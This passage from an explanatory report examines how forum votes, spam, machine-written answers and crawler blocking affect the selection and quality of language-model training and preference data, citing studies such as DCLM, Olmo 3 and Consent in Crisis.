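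Spam is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Companies have little reason to advertise in a thread about medieval history, but several might advertise in one about which peptide to buy. Reddit told The Verge that about 40 per cent of its discussions are commercial in nature. If all the detected spam were in those discussions, it would make up 0.5 per cent of them on average, and presumably much more in the few product categories where a recommendation is worth most. A low rate for the whole site is therefore weak evidence that the answer to a particular shopping question is not spam.

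### Machine-written answers

Chatbots greatly reduced the effort needed to write for points. In the invented example from the theory of rewards, an hour of quick answers earned 90 points and an hour of careful ones 60. Someone who pasted in 40 generated answers an hour, averaging half an upvote each, would earn 200. Even if every answer also received one downvote, losing two points each time, the total would be 120.

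Stack Overflow banned answers generated by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after its release. The moderators explained that the answers read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, cites a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. Users still preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human answers about a third of the time, usually because of their style. The study tested an early ChatGPT, so its error rate does not apply to the models of 2026, but answers from that period are still in the archives.

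Many other sites in the Stack Exchange network announced similar rules. To see what people posted afterwards, Liu analysed 3.8 million answers written on 170 of the sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu excluded Stack Overflow because it is so large that it would have dominated the results.

Liu counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, the frequency of these words was about 14 per cent above its earlier trend. Word frequencies can drift as topics change, so Liu also compared them with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common. The list that rose most was about 7 per cent above its trend, so ordinary drift is very unlikely to explain the increase in the 56 words.

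However, Liu did not observe whether anyone used a model, and the 14 per cent is not the share of answers that a machine wrote. Before 2023, 5.6 per cent of answers contained at least one of the words. If that share also rose by 14 per cent, it reached 6.4 per cent. Let $q$ be the chance that a machine-written answer contains one of the words. The share of machine-written answers is then

$$p = \frac{0.064 - 0.056}{q - 0.056}$$

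The share of answers that were machine-written is between 5 and 6 per cent if $q$ is 0.2, and slightly under 2 per cent if $q$ is 0.5. It could be close to zero if people picked up the telltale words from reading chatbots' replies. It could also be higher than any of these figures if users removed those words before posting.

Some details cast doubt on the idea that people were pasting in raw output. "Delve" and "tapestry", two of the words on the list, did not become more common. "Ensure" accounts for a good part of the rise, though use of the other listed words still rose by 10 per cent. The list comes from studies of scientific writing, so it may be a poor match for how chatbots answer practical questions.

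The increase differed greatly between sites. Liu compared 15 characteristics of the sites before ChatGPT, and the best predictor of the increase was how often people edited answers in the 30 days after they were posted. On the least edited third of sites, the words became about 29 per cent more common relative to the ordinary words, while on the most edited third they did not become more common. The largest increases were on small technology sites, such as those for Magento (software for online shops) and Monero (a cryptocurrency). The sites for sceptics and role-playing games had no increase.

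The pattern also appears among answers that nobody ever edited, and it depends on how often writers revise their own answers, not on how often other people edit them. The data therefore do not support the obvious explanation, that other users corrected or removed machine-written text. People who return to improve their answers may be less inclined to paste in one from a chatbot, or the small technology sites may have had more questions that a chatbot could answer and more tolerance for such answers. Liu had not planned to study editing and found the pattern by screening all 15 characteristics. It held up in several checks, including random splits of the sites, but nobody has yet tested it on another platform.

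The evidence on deleted answers is also incomplete. Only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers were deleted between September 2023 and April 2024. On sites with a lot of code, deleted answers written after ChatGPT's release used the listed words nearly twice as often as those that remained, which suggests that moderators were finding at least some machine-written text. Most of the removals may have happened earlier, in the first months after the ban, for which Liu has only indirect evidence.

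The study also cannot show whether the bans worked, because Liu had no record of which sites adopted one. It cannot show whether people posted generated answers for points either, because a user who wanted to help a stranger quickly might have pasted in the same text. Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem* notes that there is no reliable estimate of how much of Reddit's content AI has written.

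Liu suspects that more generated text enters training data from lightly edited sites. If so, a developer who gave the whole Stack Exchange network a single weight would treat the Magento and role-playing sites alike, although their vocabulary changed very differently after 2022.

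## Training-data records: how votes become quality labels

In their published records, developers describe choosing forum text by votes rather than by how often people edit it. Votes also affect pages that nobody voted on, because some developers use popular Reddit posts as examples of good writing when they filter the rest of the web.

Most of these records come from universities and non-profit institutes. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that the companies behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *DataComp-LM* with models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Mistral, whose makers give at most a rough description of the data. Laboratories that don't disclose their data may rely on votes more than the open projects do, or not at all.

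### Cut-offs for karma and score

The use of votes as quality labels for training data dates back at least to 2019, when OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only pages whose links had earned at least three karma. Users were voting on the link as a contribution to Reddit, so a page could qualify because people found its headline funny.

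Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (word fragments), filters Reddit comments by their own scores. Its Reddit portion draws on 378 million posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments that scored below 3 or were shorter than 500 characters, and everything from 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that hosted adult content. Reddit text makes up 89 billion tokens, or about 3 per cent of the collection.

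They justify the vote rule by saying that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread or to provoke emotional arguments. Neither has much to do with whether a comment is correct. A reply that corrects bad advice sits deeper in the thread than the advice, so the rule puts corrections at a disadvantage. The length rule does too, because a correction can be short. "This turns off all certificate checking, don't use it" is only about 50 characters.

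Soldaini and colleagues also compared three ways to lay out a thread by training small models on whole threads, on partial threads, and on posts and comments as separate documents. The separate documents gave the best benchmark results, perhaps because the formatting that joined comments in the other layouts hurt performance. Dolma therefore uses separate documents, so a correction that survives the filters is no longer connected to the advice it corrects.

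Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, used a slightly higher score cut-off for Stack Exchange. YuLan is a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China. Its developers kept answers scoring at least 4, put the accepted answer first whatever its score, sorted the rest by score, and kept at most five per question. Before choosing the cut-off, they read random samples of answers at each score, but they give no figures for how well score matched quality.

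They also write that scores range from 0 to 10, but Stack Exchange scores can run into the thousands. Either they rescaled the scores without mentioning it or the description is wrong.

Both answers in the certificate example would pass, with the insecure one first, but a safer answer added years later with only three votes would not. Putting accepted answers first doesn't help with security either, since accepted and unaccepted answers in the Java audit were insecure equally often.

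For Zhihu, Zhu and colleagues filtered the writers as well as the answers. They added up each user's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers, and treated users above a threshold as high-quality. They then kept answers that had many upvotes and came from those users. The minimum length for high-quality users' answers was 100 Chinese characters instead of 200. This filtering probably removes a lot of spam, which was one of the aims, but it also treats popularity as a qualification, so a popular writer who sells consultations passes more easily than an unknown specialist.

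### A classifier built from popular explanations

A cut-off works only on text that has votes, and most web pages have none. DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a project for comparing ways of selecting training text. To rate pages without votes, its developers trained a quality classifier partly on upvoted answers from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), the Reddit community for simple explanations.

1. *Collect good examples.* Li and colleagues gathered 200,000 of these. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and replies. The rest were ELI5 questions, each joined to its top-scoring answer. A question qualified if its own score was at least 0, it had at least three comments, and the best comment scored at least 5. If two comments tied, the longer one won.
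2. *Collect ordinary examples.* They took another 200,000 documents at random from a web crawl that had already been through basic cleaning.
3. *Train the classifier.* They used fastText, a simple and very fast program that learns which words, and which pairs of neighbouring words, are more common in the good examples.
4. *Score and cut.* The program scored every document in the cleaned crawl, and they kept the top 10 per cent.

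With two classes, fastText amounts to averaging one learned number for each word and word pair. If a document has $n$ of these, with numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$, its score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. A word that is common in ELI5 answers raises the score, and one that is common in shop listings lowers it. "You can safely turn off this check" and "You can't safely turn off this check" differ by one word and two word pairs, so in a long document they would score almost the same.

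To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, changing only how the text was selected. CORE is their average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25.

| Good examples for the classifier | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
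| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

On CORE, the ELI5 mix scored 3.5 points higher than the best of the more conventional choices and 2.7 higher than no classifier. The other three classifiers did worse than no classifier, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. With better training settings, the ELI5 mix's advantage over no classifier grew to 4.4 points on CORE, and the MMLU score rose from 25.5 to 38.3, which are large gains for a program that only counts words.

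It is less clear that the votes matter. OpenWebText2, the lowest scorer on CORE, also depends on Reddit votes because, like WebText, it collects pages that users linked to. Unlike the other sources, OpenHermes and ELI5 consist of questions or instructions followed by helpful replies, and most benchmarks consist of questions. The table compares whole sources, so it cannot show whether ELI5 answers with a score of 1 would have worked as well as those with a 5.

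A small set of examples strongly influenced which pages were kept. The full process reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, and in the last step the classifier removed nine tenths of what the earlier steps had left. It could keep a page that had no votes of its own, so a supplement seller's blog that explains peptides in the friendly, patient style of an ELI5 answer would probably do well.

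### Filters and human judgment

Li and colleagues also checked whether a good filter agrees with people. Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI labelled 499 random documents as good or bad for training, with three labels for each document. One filter, which uses a language model's answer to whether a document is suitable, ranked a good document above a bad one about 82 per cent of the time. The best and worst fastText filters both did so only about 73 per cent of the time. But a model trained on text from the first filter scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31.

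Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the documents most useful for training, and suspect that people would choose too narrow a range. Alternatively, the benchmarks and the people may have been measuring different things. Under their instructions, labellers judged whether a document was useful and whether it was harmful, but not whether its claims were true. One document given as a good example in the instructions is a padded article on the pros and cons of buying a travel guide.

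Neither measure helps much with the certificate trick. Scores on a benchmark of reading comprehension and general knowledge would hardly change if a model also learned to turn off certificate checks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code.

### Repeating the best pages

The same Reddit community helped select the text for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with their training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say they followed DCLM in using OpenHermes and ELI5 as examples of good text, though they do not restate the karma rule. They added UltraChat and WildChat, two large sets of conversations with chatbots. The classifier's examples of good text therefore combine popular Reddit explanations with chatbots' replies, which may lead it to favour machine-written forum answers over terse human ones.

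DCLM either keeps a page or drops it, whereas Olmo 3 also varies how many times each page appears. Ettinger and colleagues divided their web text into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic by classifier score. They dropped the bottom 40 per cent and repeated the others according to a curve that rises with rank:

$$f(x) = C\,(x-a)^p\, e^{\lambda (x-a)} \quad \text{for } x \ge a$$

Here $x$ is a page's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), $f(x)$ is the number of copies, and $a$ is 0.4. A computer search picks $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ for each topic so that the total amount of text matches the target and the top 5 per cent appears no more than seven times on average.

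In the simplest case, $p$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, so the curve is a straight line. To keep as much text from a topic as it originally had, the developers must set $C$ to about 5.6. Pages in the top 5 per cent then appear 3.2 times on average, while only about one in seven pages just above the cut appears at all. A topic that needs more text, such as science or software development, gets a steeper curve. In the loss formula, a page with seven copies has seven times the weight of a page with one.

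Small models benefited from this repetition. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with keeping only the top 50, 30, 10 or 5 per cent of pages, using models with one billion parameters. They measured bits per byte, a form of loss that is lower when the model predicts the benchmark's answers better. The best of the four cutoffs scored 1.031 on general questions and 0.880 on code, while the repetition curve scored 1.000 and 0.719. The improvement on code is substantial, but the benchmark's answers seldom depend on whether a script is safe to run.

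Ettinger and colleagues used the classifier again for midtraining. About 22 billion of that stage's 100 billion tokens come from web pages that the classifier scored in the top 10 per cent. Another five billion come from a crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites, which was filtered even more strictly with the same classifier.

### Reddit threads as flashcards

Midtraining also includes Reddit To Flashcards, a dataset derived from Reddit that supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues picked communities on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions with answers, in seven formats. The dataset contains 101 million documents, averaging about 58 tokens each.

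Ettinger and colleagues do not describe a minimum score for the comments or a step that checks the answers. For another set in the same mix, made up of puzzles that a Python program can verify, they removed the model-written solutions that failed. No program can verify a comment about medieval trade that way. GPT-4o mini may have corrected some errors or added new ones as it rewrote the comments.

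The flashcard format could make an error worse because it presents one answer as right and several as wrong, while a Reddit comment often includes an "I think" and may have replies that disagree. If somebody converted the certificate thread into a flashcard, turning off the check could become the right answer to "How do you fix this error?", and installing the missing certificate might appear among the wrong ones.

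The flashcards improved benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on five billion tokens of flashcards and five billion of web text. Compared with training on ten billion tokens of web text alone, this mix raised scores by more than two points on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, and by three points on MMLU.

Part of this gain may come from practice with the format, since the set was a response to the variety of questions in multiple-choice tests. After 600 billion training tokens, YuLan still scored close to chance on MMLU, and its developers found that adding exam questions helped a lot, partly because ordinary text seldom contains multiple-choice questions. But if most of the flashcards were wrong, we would expect MMLU scores to fall. The gain is modest evidence that the answers are usually right on textbook subjects, which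 are also the subjects where Reddit users have the least to sell.

Flashcards make up only about 0.1 per cent of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining, but they may have more influence than that share suggests because they come near the end. Ettinger and colleagues took particular care to remove benchmark questions from this stage because research they cite suggests that models memorise most strongly late in training.

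### From upvotes to preference data

Votes have a more direct effect when developers use them as preference data, because the reward model then learns to predict what voters liked. The best-known recipe comes from Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, who used Stack Exchange answers. As later users of the method reproduce it, an answer with $u$ upvotes gets the label

$$\ell = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if accepted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

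and answers with a negative score get −1. For any two answers to the same question, the one with the higher label counts as better. The logarithm means that each extra point takes about twice as many upvotes as the last, and the acceptance bonus is worth roughly a doubling of the votes.

The Java security audit found mean scores of 14 for insecure answers and 5 for secure ones. If we treat those scores as upvotes, the rule gives the following labels.

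| Answer | Upvotes | $\log_2(1+u)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average insecure Java answer | 14 | 3.91 | 4 |
| Average secure Java answer | 5 | 2.58 | 3 |
| Certificate trick (invented, accepted) | 240 | 7.91 | 9 |
| Careful reply (invented) | 31 | 5.00 | 5 |

Based on votes, the average insecure answer would beat the average secure one. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from answers to different questions, and a reward model compares answers to the same question. A few very popular answers also raised the insecure average, so for a typical pair of Java answers the label may be nearly random with respect to security.

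Rounding removes some meaningless differences. Answers with 11 to 21 upvotes all get a 4, so a pair with 12 and 18 has no winner. But rounding does not help when a small difference crosses a boundary. In the earlier example of a lucky early vote, the two equally good answers had 20 and 25 upvotes, so they would get labels of 4 and 5.

The next stage of training can magnify a weak preference. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, give a recent example of the whole procedure. They started from a small Llama model and used a dataset with more than ten million question-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, including upvotes and acceptance marks. The dataset's makers had filtered it much as Askell and colleagues did. After training a reward model on the preferred answers, Xu and Zubiaga adjusted the language model to maximise

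$$R = r - \beta\, D$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $D$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose the labels favour the insecure kind of answer in a share $q$ of pairs. If the reward model fits this exactly, the insecure answer leads by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The best the language model can then do is to multiply the odds of giving the insecure answer by

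$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $q$ is 0.5, nothing changes. If $q$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the insecure answer rise about 58-fold, so a model that gave it 10 per cent of the time would give it about 87 per cent of the time. If voters favoured the secure answer by the same margin, the rate would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The effect should be much smaller in real training, which stops well short of this ideal and uses a reward model that responds to many features besides security. But a slight bias in the votes can still matter more here than in pretraining, where the model imitates the mixture it sees.

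Xu and Zubiaga did not test for this kind of correctness, but they found that training with a reward model made the output more detailed and structured, and also longer and more repetitive. The added length matches what askers seem to like, since the answers they accept are often the longest. However, the paper pooled these results with those from a second task whose preferences came from language models, so Stack Exchange voters may not be the cause.

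Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of paired Reddit comments, tries to correct for the extra time that early comments have to collect votes. It uses a pair only if the comment with the higher score came later. Readers probably liked that comment better, since it scored higher despite having less time. If the earlier comment has the higher score, the extra time may be the only reason.

This would exclude the certificate pair, because the trick was posted within minutes and the careful reply came later. It handles timing well and should remove many answers that won by being quick, but it doesn't correct for differences in quality that voters can't see. If the careful reply had come first and the trick had overtaken it in votes, the pair would qualify, with the insecure answer as the winner.

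### Benchmark gains and their critics

The gains in DCLM and Olmo 3 come from controlled comparisons and are too large to dismiss, but critics have questioned what they measure. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, "The data-quality illusion", which found that filtering with a quality classifier may improve benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting the high-quality text. If the classifier selects text similar to its good examples, such as ELI5 answers, a model trained on that text ought to predict those examples better. If it doesn't, the classifier may be helping in some other way, for example by removing rubbish or by favouring pages that resemble test questions.

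Mohri and colleagues also mention Gao (2021), who found that very strict filtering can hurt performance and suggested Goodhart's law as the reason. The law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A classifier may separate ordinary pages from bad ones quite well, but give its highest scores to pages that merely have the most typical vocabulary. Marketers could make this worse if they learned which style scores well.

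Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers should filter training data at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters, ranging from a simple test for English to the full DCLM procedure. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the text many times. Filtering helped small models, but the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters.

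The DCLM procedure kept only 2.1 per cent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so training on one billion tokens meant repeating the same pages about 70 times. A large model soon stops learning anything new from them, while the worse pages still contain something new, which explains the result. But when computing power is scarcer than text, repeating good pages can work better than adding worse ones. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues (2025) that found this at low compute budgets, which supports the method used for Olmo 3.

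From experiments with larger samples, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on a filtered version at about $10^{30}$ calculations. This is about nine million times what DCLM's largest model took, and far beyond any training run so far. The estimate is also for RefinedWeb, a set of simple cleaning rules, rather than the classifier trained on ELI5. Developers with ordinary budgets therefore still have good reason to filter, and the study does not show that they should stop using votes.

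Its most relevant finding for forum answers is that large models coped well with junk in their training text. Mohri and colleagues added random strings of letters in some runs and web pages with the words in random order in others. The shuffled pages even helped in most cases, presumably because they still showed which words belong together. These results don't necessarily mean that a few thousand bad answers in a training set are harmless.

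But unlike random text, a bad answer can push a model toward a particular false belief. The copies of the certificate trick all recommend the same thing, in clear language and with working code. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some data could do harm, such as "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data", but say they do not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. That may well be true of the web as a whole but wrong for a narrow subject such as Java's encrypted connections, where most of the answers in the audit were insecure.

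## Measurements of paywalls, licences and crawler blocks

Developers can filter only the text they can get, and a growing number of website owners ask AI companies not to collect theirs. If careful writers close their sites while advertisers leave theirs open, a larger share of training text will be self-interested, even if nobody changes what they write.

### Who gains from closing

A publisher whose income comes from readers loses money when a chatbot passes on its articles for free, so it has a reason to block AI crawlers or charge for access. A company that sells supplements has a reason to let crawlers in, because it wants as many people as possible to see its claims and gets free advertising when a chatbot repeats them.

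Suppose a developer could once copy 100 careful sources and 100 promotional ones. If 60 of the careful sources and 9 of the promotional ones block crawlers, 40 and 91 are left. Careful sources then make up 40 of 131, or about 31 per cent of the pool instead of half. In general, blocking multiplies the ratio of careful to promotional sources by

$$\frac{1-b_c}{1-b_p}$$

where $b_c$ and $b_p$ are the shares of careful and promotional sources that block. In the example this is 0.40/0.91, or 0.44. The damage depends on the starting point. With nine careful sources for every promotional one, the same blocking would lower the careful share only from 90 to 80 per cent.

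Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, proves a related result for publishers who depend on visitors from search engines. A publisher of quality $\theta$, between 0 and 1, earns $r(1-e)\theta$ if its site stays open. Here $r$ is the income from search visitors per unit of quality, and $e$ is the share of it that the publisher loses because an AI search engine answers the question itself. If the publisher blocks the crawler, it earns $\omega\theta - \kappa$, where $\omega$ is what subscriptions or licences pay per unit of quality and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost of closing. It therefore stays open only if

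$$\theta\,[\omega - r(1-e)] \le \kappa$$

For example, if $r = 1$, $\omega = 0.6$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, no publisher closes until $e$ passes 0.6. When $e$ reaches 0.8, the bracket equals 0.4, and every publisher with quality above 0.5 closes. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the open sites falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

In the model, the best publishers close off their work first because better work earns more from subscriptions, while closing it off costs every publisher the same. These assumptions seem plausible for newspapers. The model leaves out advertisers. Including them would strengthen the result, since they lose nothing when a chatbot repeats their message.

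*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers with others that had not, or had not yet. Weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking. A separate panel of households showed a similar but less certain fall, so publishers probably lost human readers as well as bot visits. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024.

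Writers on answer platforms seldom control access to their answers. If Stack Overflow blocks a crawler, the crawler loses quick tricks and careful replies alike. Such blocks can change how much each site contributes to training data, but the mix of answers from a single site changes only if something else happens, such as careful writers leaving.

### Counts of blocked crawlers

Website owners usually use a small file called robots.txt to specify which pages each crawler may copy, but a crawler can ignore it.

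*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the spread of these requests across 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open training sets, including Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text came from sites that fully blocked the crawler of at least one AI company or web archive. By April 2024 this had risen to 5 to 7 per cent, and to 20 to 33 per cent for the largest sources. News sites, forums and social media did most of the blocking, so Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect the blocks to shift toward online shops and organisations' websites.

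These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as closed even if it blocked only one crawler. Among the largest sources of one dataset, the sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9 per cent of the text, while those that blocked Meta held only 4.1 per cent.

The percentages in the example come from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), which compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones and 9.1 per cent of the misinformation ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler. The reputable share had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

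In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found a similar gap for GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. They used the same rating website, so the two studies do not independently confirm which outlets are reputable.

The last column of this table applies each pair of rates to a pool that starts out half reputable.

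| What the researchers measured | Reputable sites | Unreliable sites | Reputable share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt blocks any AI crawler (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 60.0% | 9.1% | 31% |
| robots.txt blocks GPTBot (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 52.5% | 4.8% | 33% |
| robots.txt blocks GPTBot (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 55.4% | 3.7% | 32% |
| Server refuses ClaudeBot (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 24.8% | 25.6% | 50% |

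The last row is the best evidence against the selection argument. Some sites refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. To measure this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as reputable sites did, but refused the other crawler less often (10.2 per cent against 18.0 per cent).

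Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both, only one also blocked both in robots.txt, whereas 230 of the 486 reputable sites did. Perhaps a hosting or security company refuses crawlers for many of these sites without the owner having decided to. A pool built by crawlers that respect robots.txt would tilt much further towards misinformation than one built by crawlers that stop only when a server refuses them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt, so the first three rows probably matter more for those organisations.

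A site that spreads false stories may have nothing to sell, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give a more direct figure for sellers. In 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot, but only 4.0 per cent of shopping sites did.

A newer count covers companies that want attention. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 young business-software and finance companies on 7 October 2026. Eighteen of them (3.2 per cent) blocked at least one crawler that collects training text, and three (0.5 per cent) blocked one that serves AI search. Fifteen of the eighteen left all the search crawlers open, which makes sense for a company that wants chatbots to cite it but doesn't want its text used for training.

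Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI search, but they set their rules before collecting the data, and the counts are simple. The counts don't show that sites deliberately chose to stay open. In 467 of the 569 cases, the site's rules did not name any AI crawler, and many small companies may leave their sites open because nobody thought about it. The selection argument depends only on which sites are open, whatever the reason.

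These studies mostly cover news sites and companies' own pages, so their findings apply only in a limited way to answer platforms. Forums were among the sites that closed early, which removed the same share of their honest answers and their hidden advertisements from the available text. A marketer whose posts are now behind a login can start posting on an open site, while a volunteer who enjoys a particular community has less reason to move. Over time, this could make open forums more promotional than closed ones, but the crawler counts cannot show whether it does.

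### Models trained without the blocked pages

A skew in the available text does not necessarily do a model much harm. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. They removed the 8 per cent of the text that came from sites blocking AI crawlers as of January 2025. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the remaining text.

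On ten general tests, the model trained without the blocked pages averaged 42.8 and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. That lead comes entirely from one test, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. On the other nine, the model trained without the blocked pages averaged 0.3 points less. Both differences are tiny. When Fan and colleagues also removed pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had blocked crawlers, the average was still 42.6.

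One reason is that blocked text survives in copies. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. After the removal, 0.267 per cent still did, often because another site had republished the article. For Stack Exchange, the share fell from 0.539 to 0.348 per cent, but the remaining matches were mostly passages that users had quoted from other websites, so they are not evidence that the answers survive.

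The model without the blocked pages did worse at recognising facts altered to deceive it and at answering questions based on tables and lists. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues added some of the blocked pages late in training to a model that had never seen them. Adding medical pages noticeably improved its performance on questions that need specialist knowledge. Sellers also have a lot to gain from open text about medicine, as the peptide posts on r/biohackers suggest.

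The overall mix of documents barely changed, though news and science articles became somewhat less common and personal blogs more common. The shift is much smaller than the fall from 50 to 31 per cent in the example, because most web pages are neither careful journalism nor promotion, and few block crawlers. But none of these tests includes questions about which supplement or software product to buy, where a missing independent review would matter most.

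Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the same tilt in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of text from outlets with high ratings for accuracy fell from 0.46 per cent in a 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in a 2025 release, though blocking may not be the only cause. However, the share of text that a quality classifier rated as educational grew from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. This measure doesn't show the feared decline in quality, although well-written advertisements could also raise it.

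Old copies delay the effect further. Common Crawl, the public archive behind these collections, follows the robots.txt rules in force when it visits, so pages it copied in 2019 remain in the archive even if the site began blocking crawlers in 2024. More than a fifth of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Developers can choose to apply the newer restrictions to older copies. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Apertus*, removing such sites from the training data of an open model.

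### Paywalls on answer platforms

Stack Overflow began as a reaction to the paywall at Experts Exchange, an older site for computing questions that hid solutions from visitors unless they paid or earned access by answering. Jeff Atwood, Spolsky's co-founder, described Stack Overflow as a kind of anti-Experts Exchange when he introduced it in 2008. Its contributors publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, and for years the site released its full archive for download. That openness is a large part of why Stack Overflow's text is so prominent in older training sets, while answers from Experts Exchange reached far fewer of them.

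Quora fits the selection argument more closely because individual writers can decide whether to put their answers behind a paywall. In 2021 it introduced Quora+, a subscription that gives readers access to these answers, and it shares the fees with their writers. A specialist who wants to earn from readers has a reason to lock an answer, while a consultant looking for clients or a plumber recommending his own firm has a strong reason to leave it open. Comparing locked and open answers on the same subject would be a good test of the argument.

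However, paywalled material is not always expertise. Much of the paid material on Zhihu is short fiction, and leaving it out of training data would probably matter little to a model's medical advice. Experts can also sell talks and still give good advice for free, since the free answers that probably advertised Zhihu's paid talks were no worse than before.

### Licences

Companies can buy access to text that is closed to the public. In 2024, OpenAI joined Google in paying for Reddit's posts, and Stack Overflow made deals with both companies. These deals weaken the simple version of the selection argument, because a block may be the first step toward a sale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found several newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, that allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other companies'.

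In the earlier example, suppose one developer buys access to half of the 60 careful sources that closed. It can then read 70 careful sources and 91 promotional ones, which raises the careful share from 31 per cent to 43. For a university laboratory that cannot afford the licences, the share stays at 31 per cent. The effect of closure therefore depends on whether a developer can pay for licences, and it is probably largest for the open projects whose data researchers can inspect.

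Unlike a newspaper licence, a forum licence covers everything on the site. A company that pays for Reddit's posts gets careful explanations along with skincare promotion and posts by peptide sellers. The licence restores the volume of forum text but doesn't improve the mix unless the buyer also receives data that helps it recognise spam, such as removal records and account histories.

Licences are also a minor business for Reddit, which earns most of its income from advertising. Its shares still fell by 21 per cent after it announced no new AI deals with its second-quarter results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026) reports that Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter, 54 per cent more than a year earlier. Referrals from search fell by more than a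 million a week in October. Like a publisher in Peyronnet's model, Reddit loses money when people read its content elsewhere, but it can also lose new readers by hiding posts from crawlers and logged-out visitors.

### Lawsuits over scraping

Reddit is also suing companies it accuses of taking its posts without a licence. Neither of its two main cases has reached a decision on the merits.

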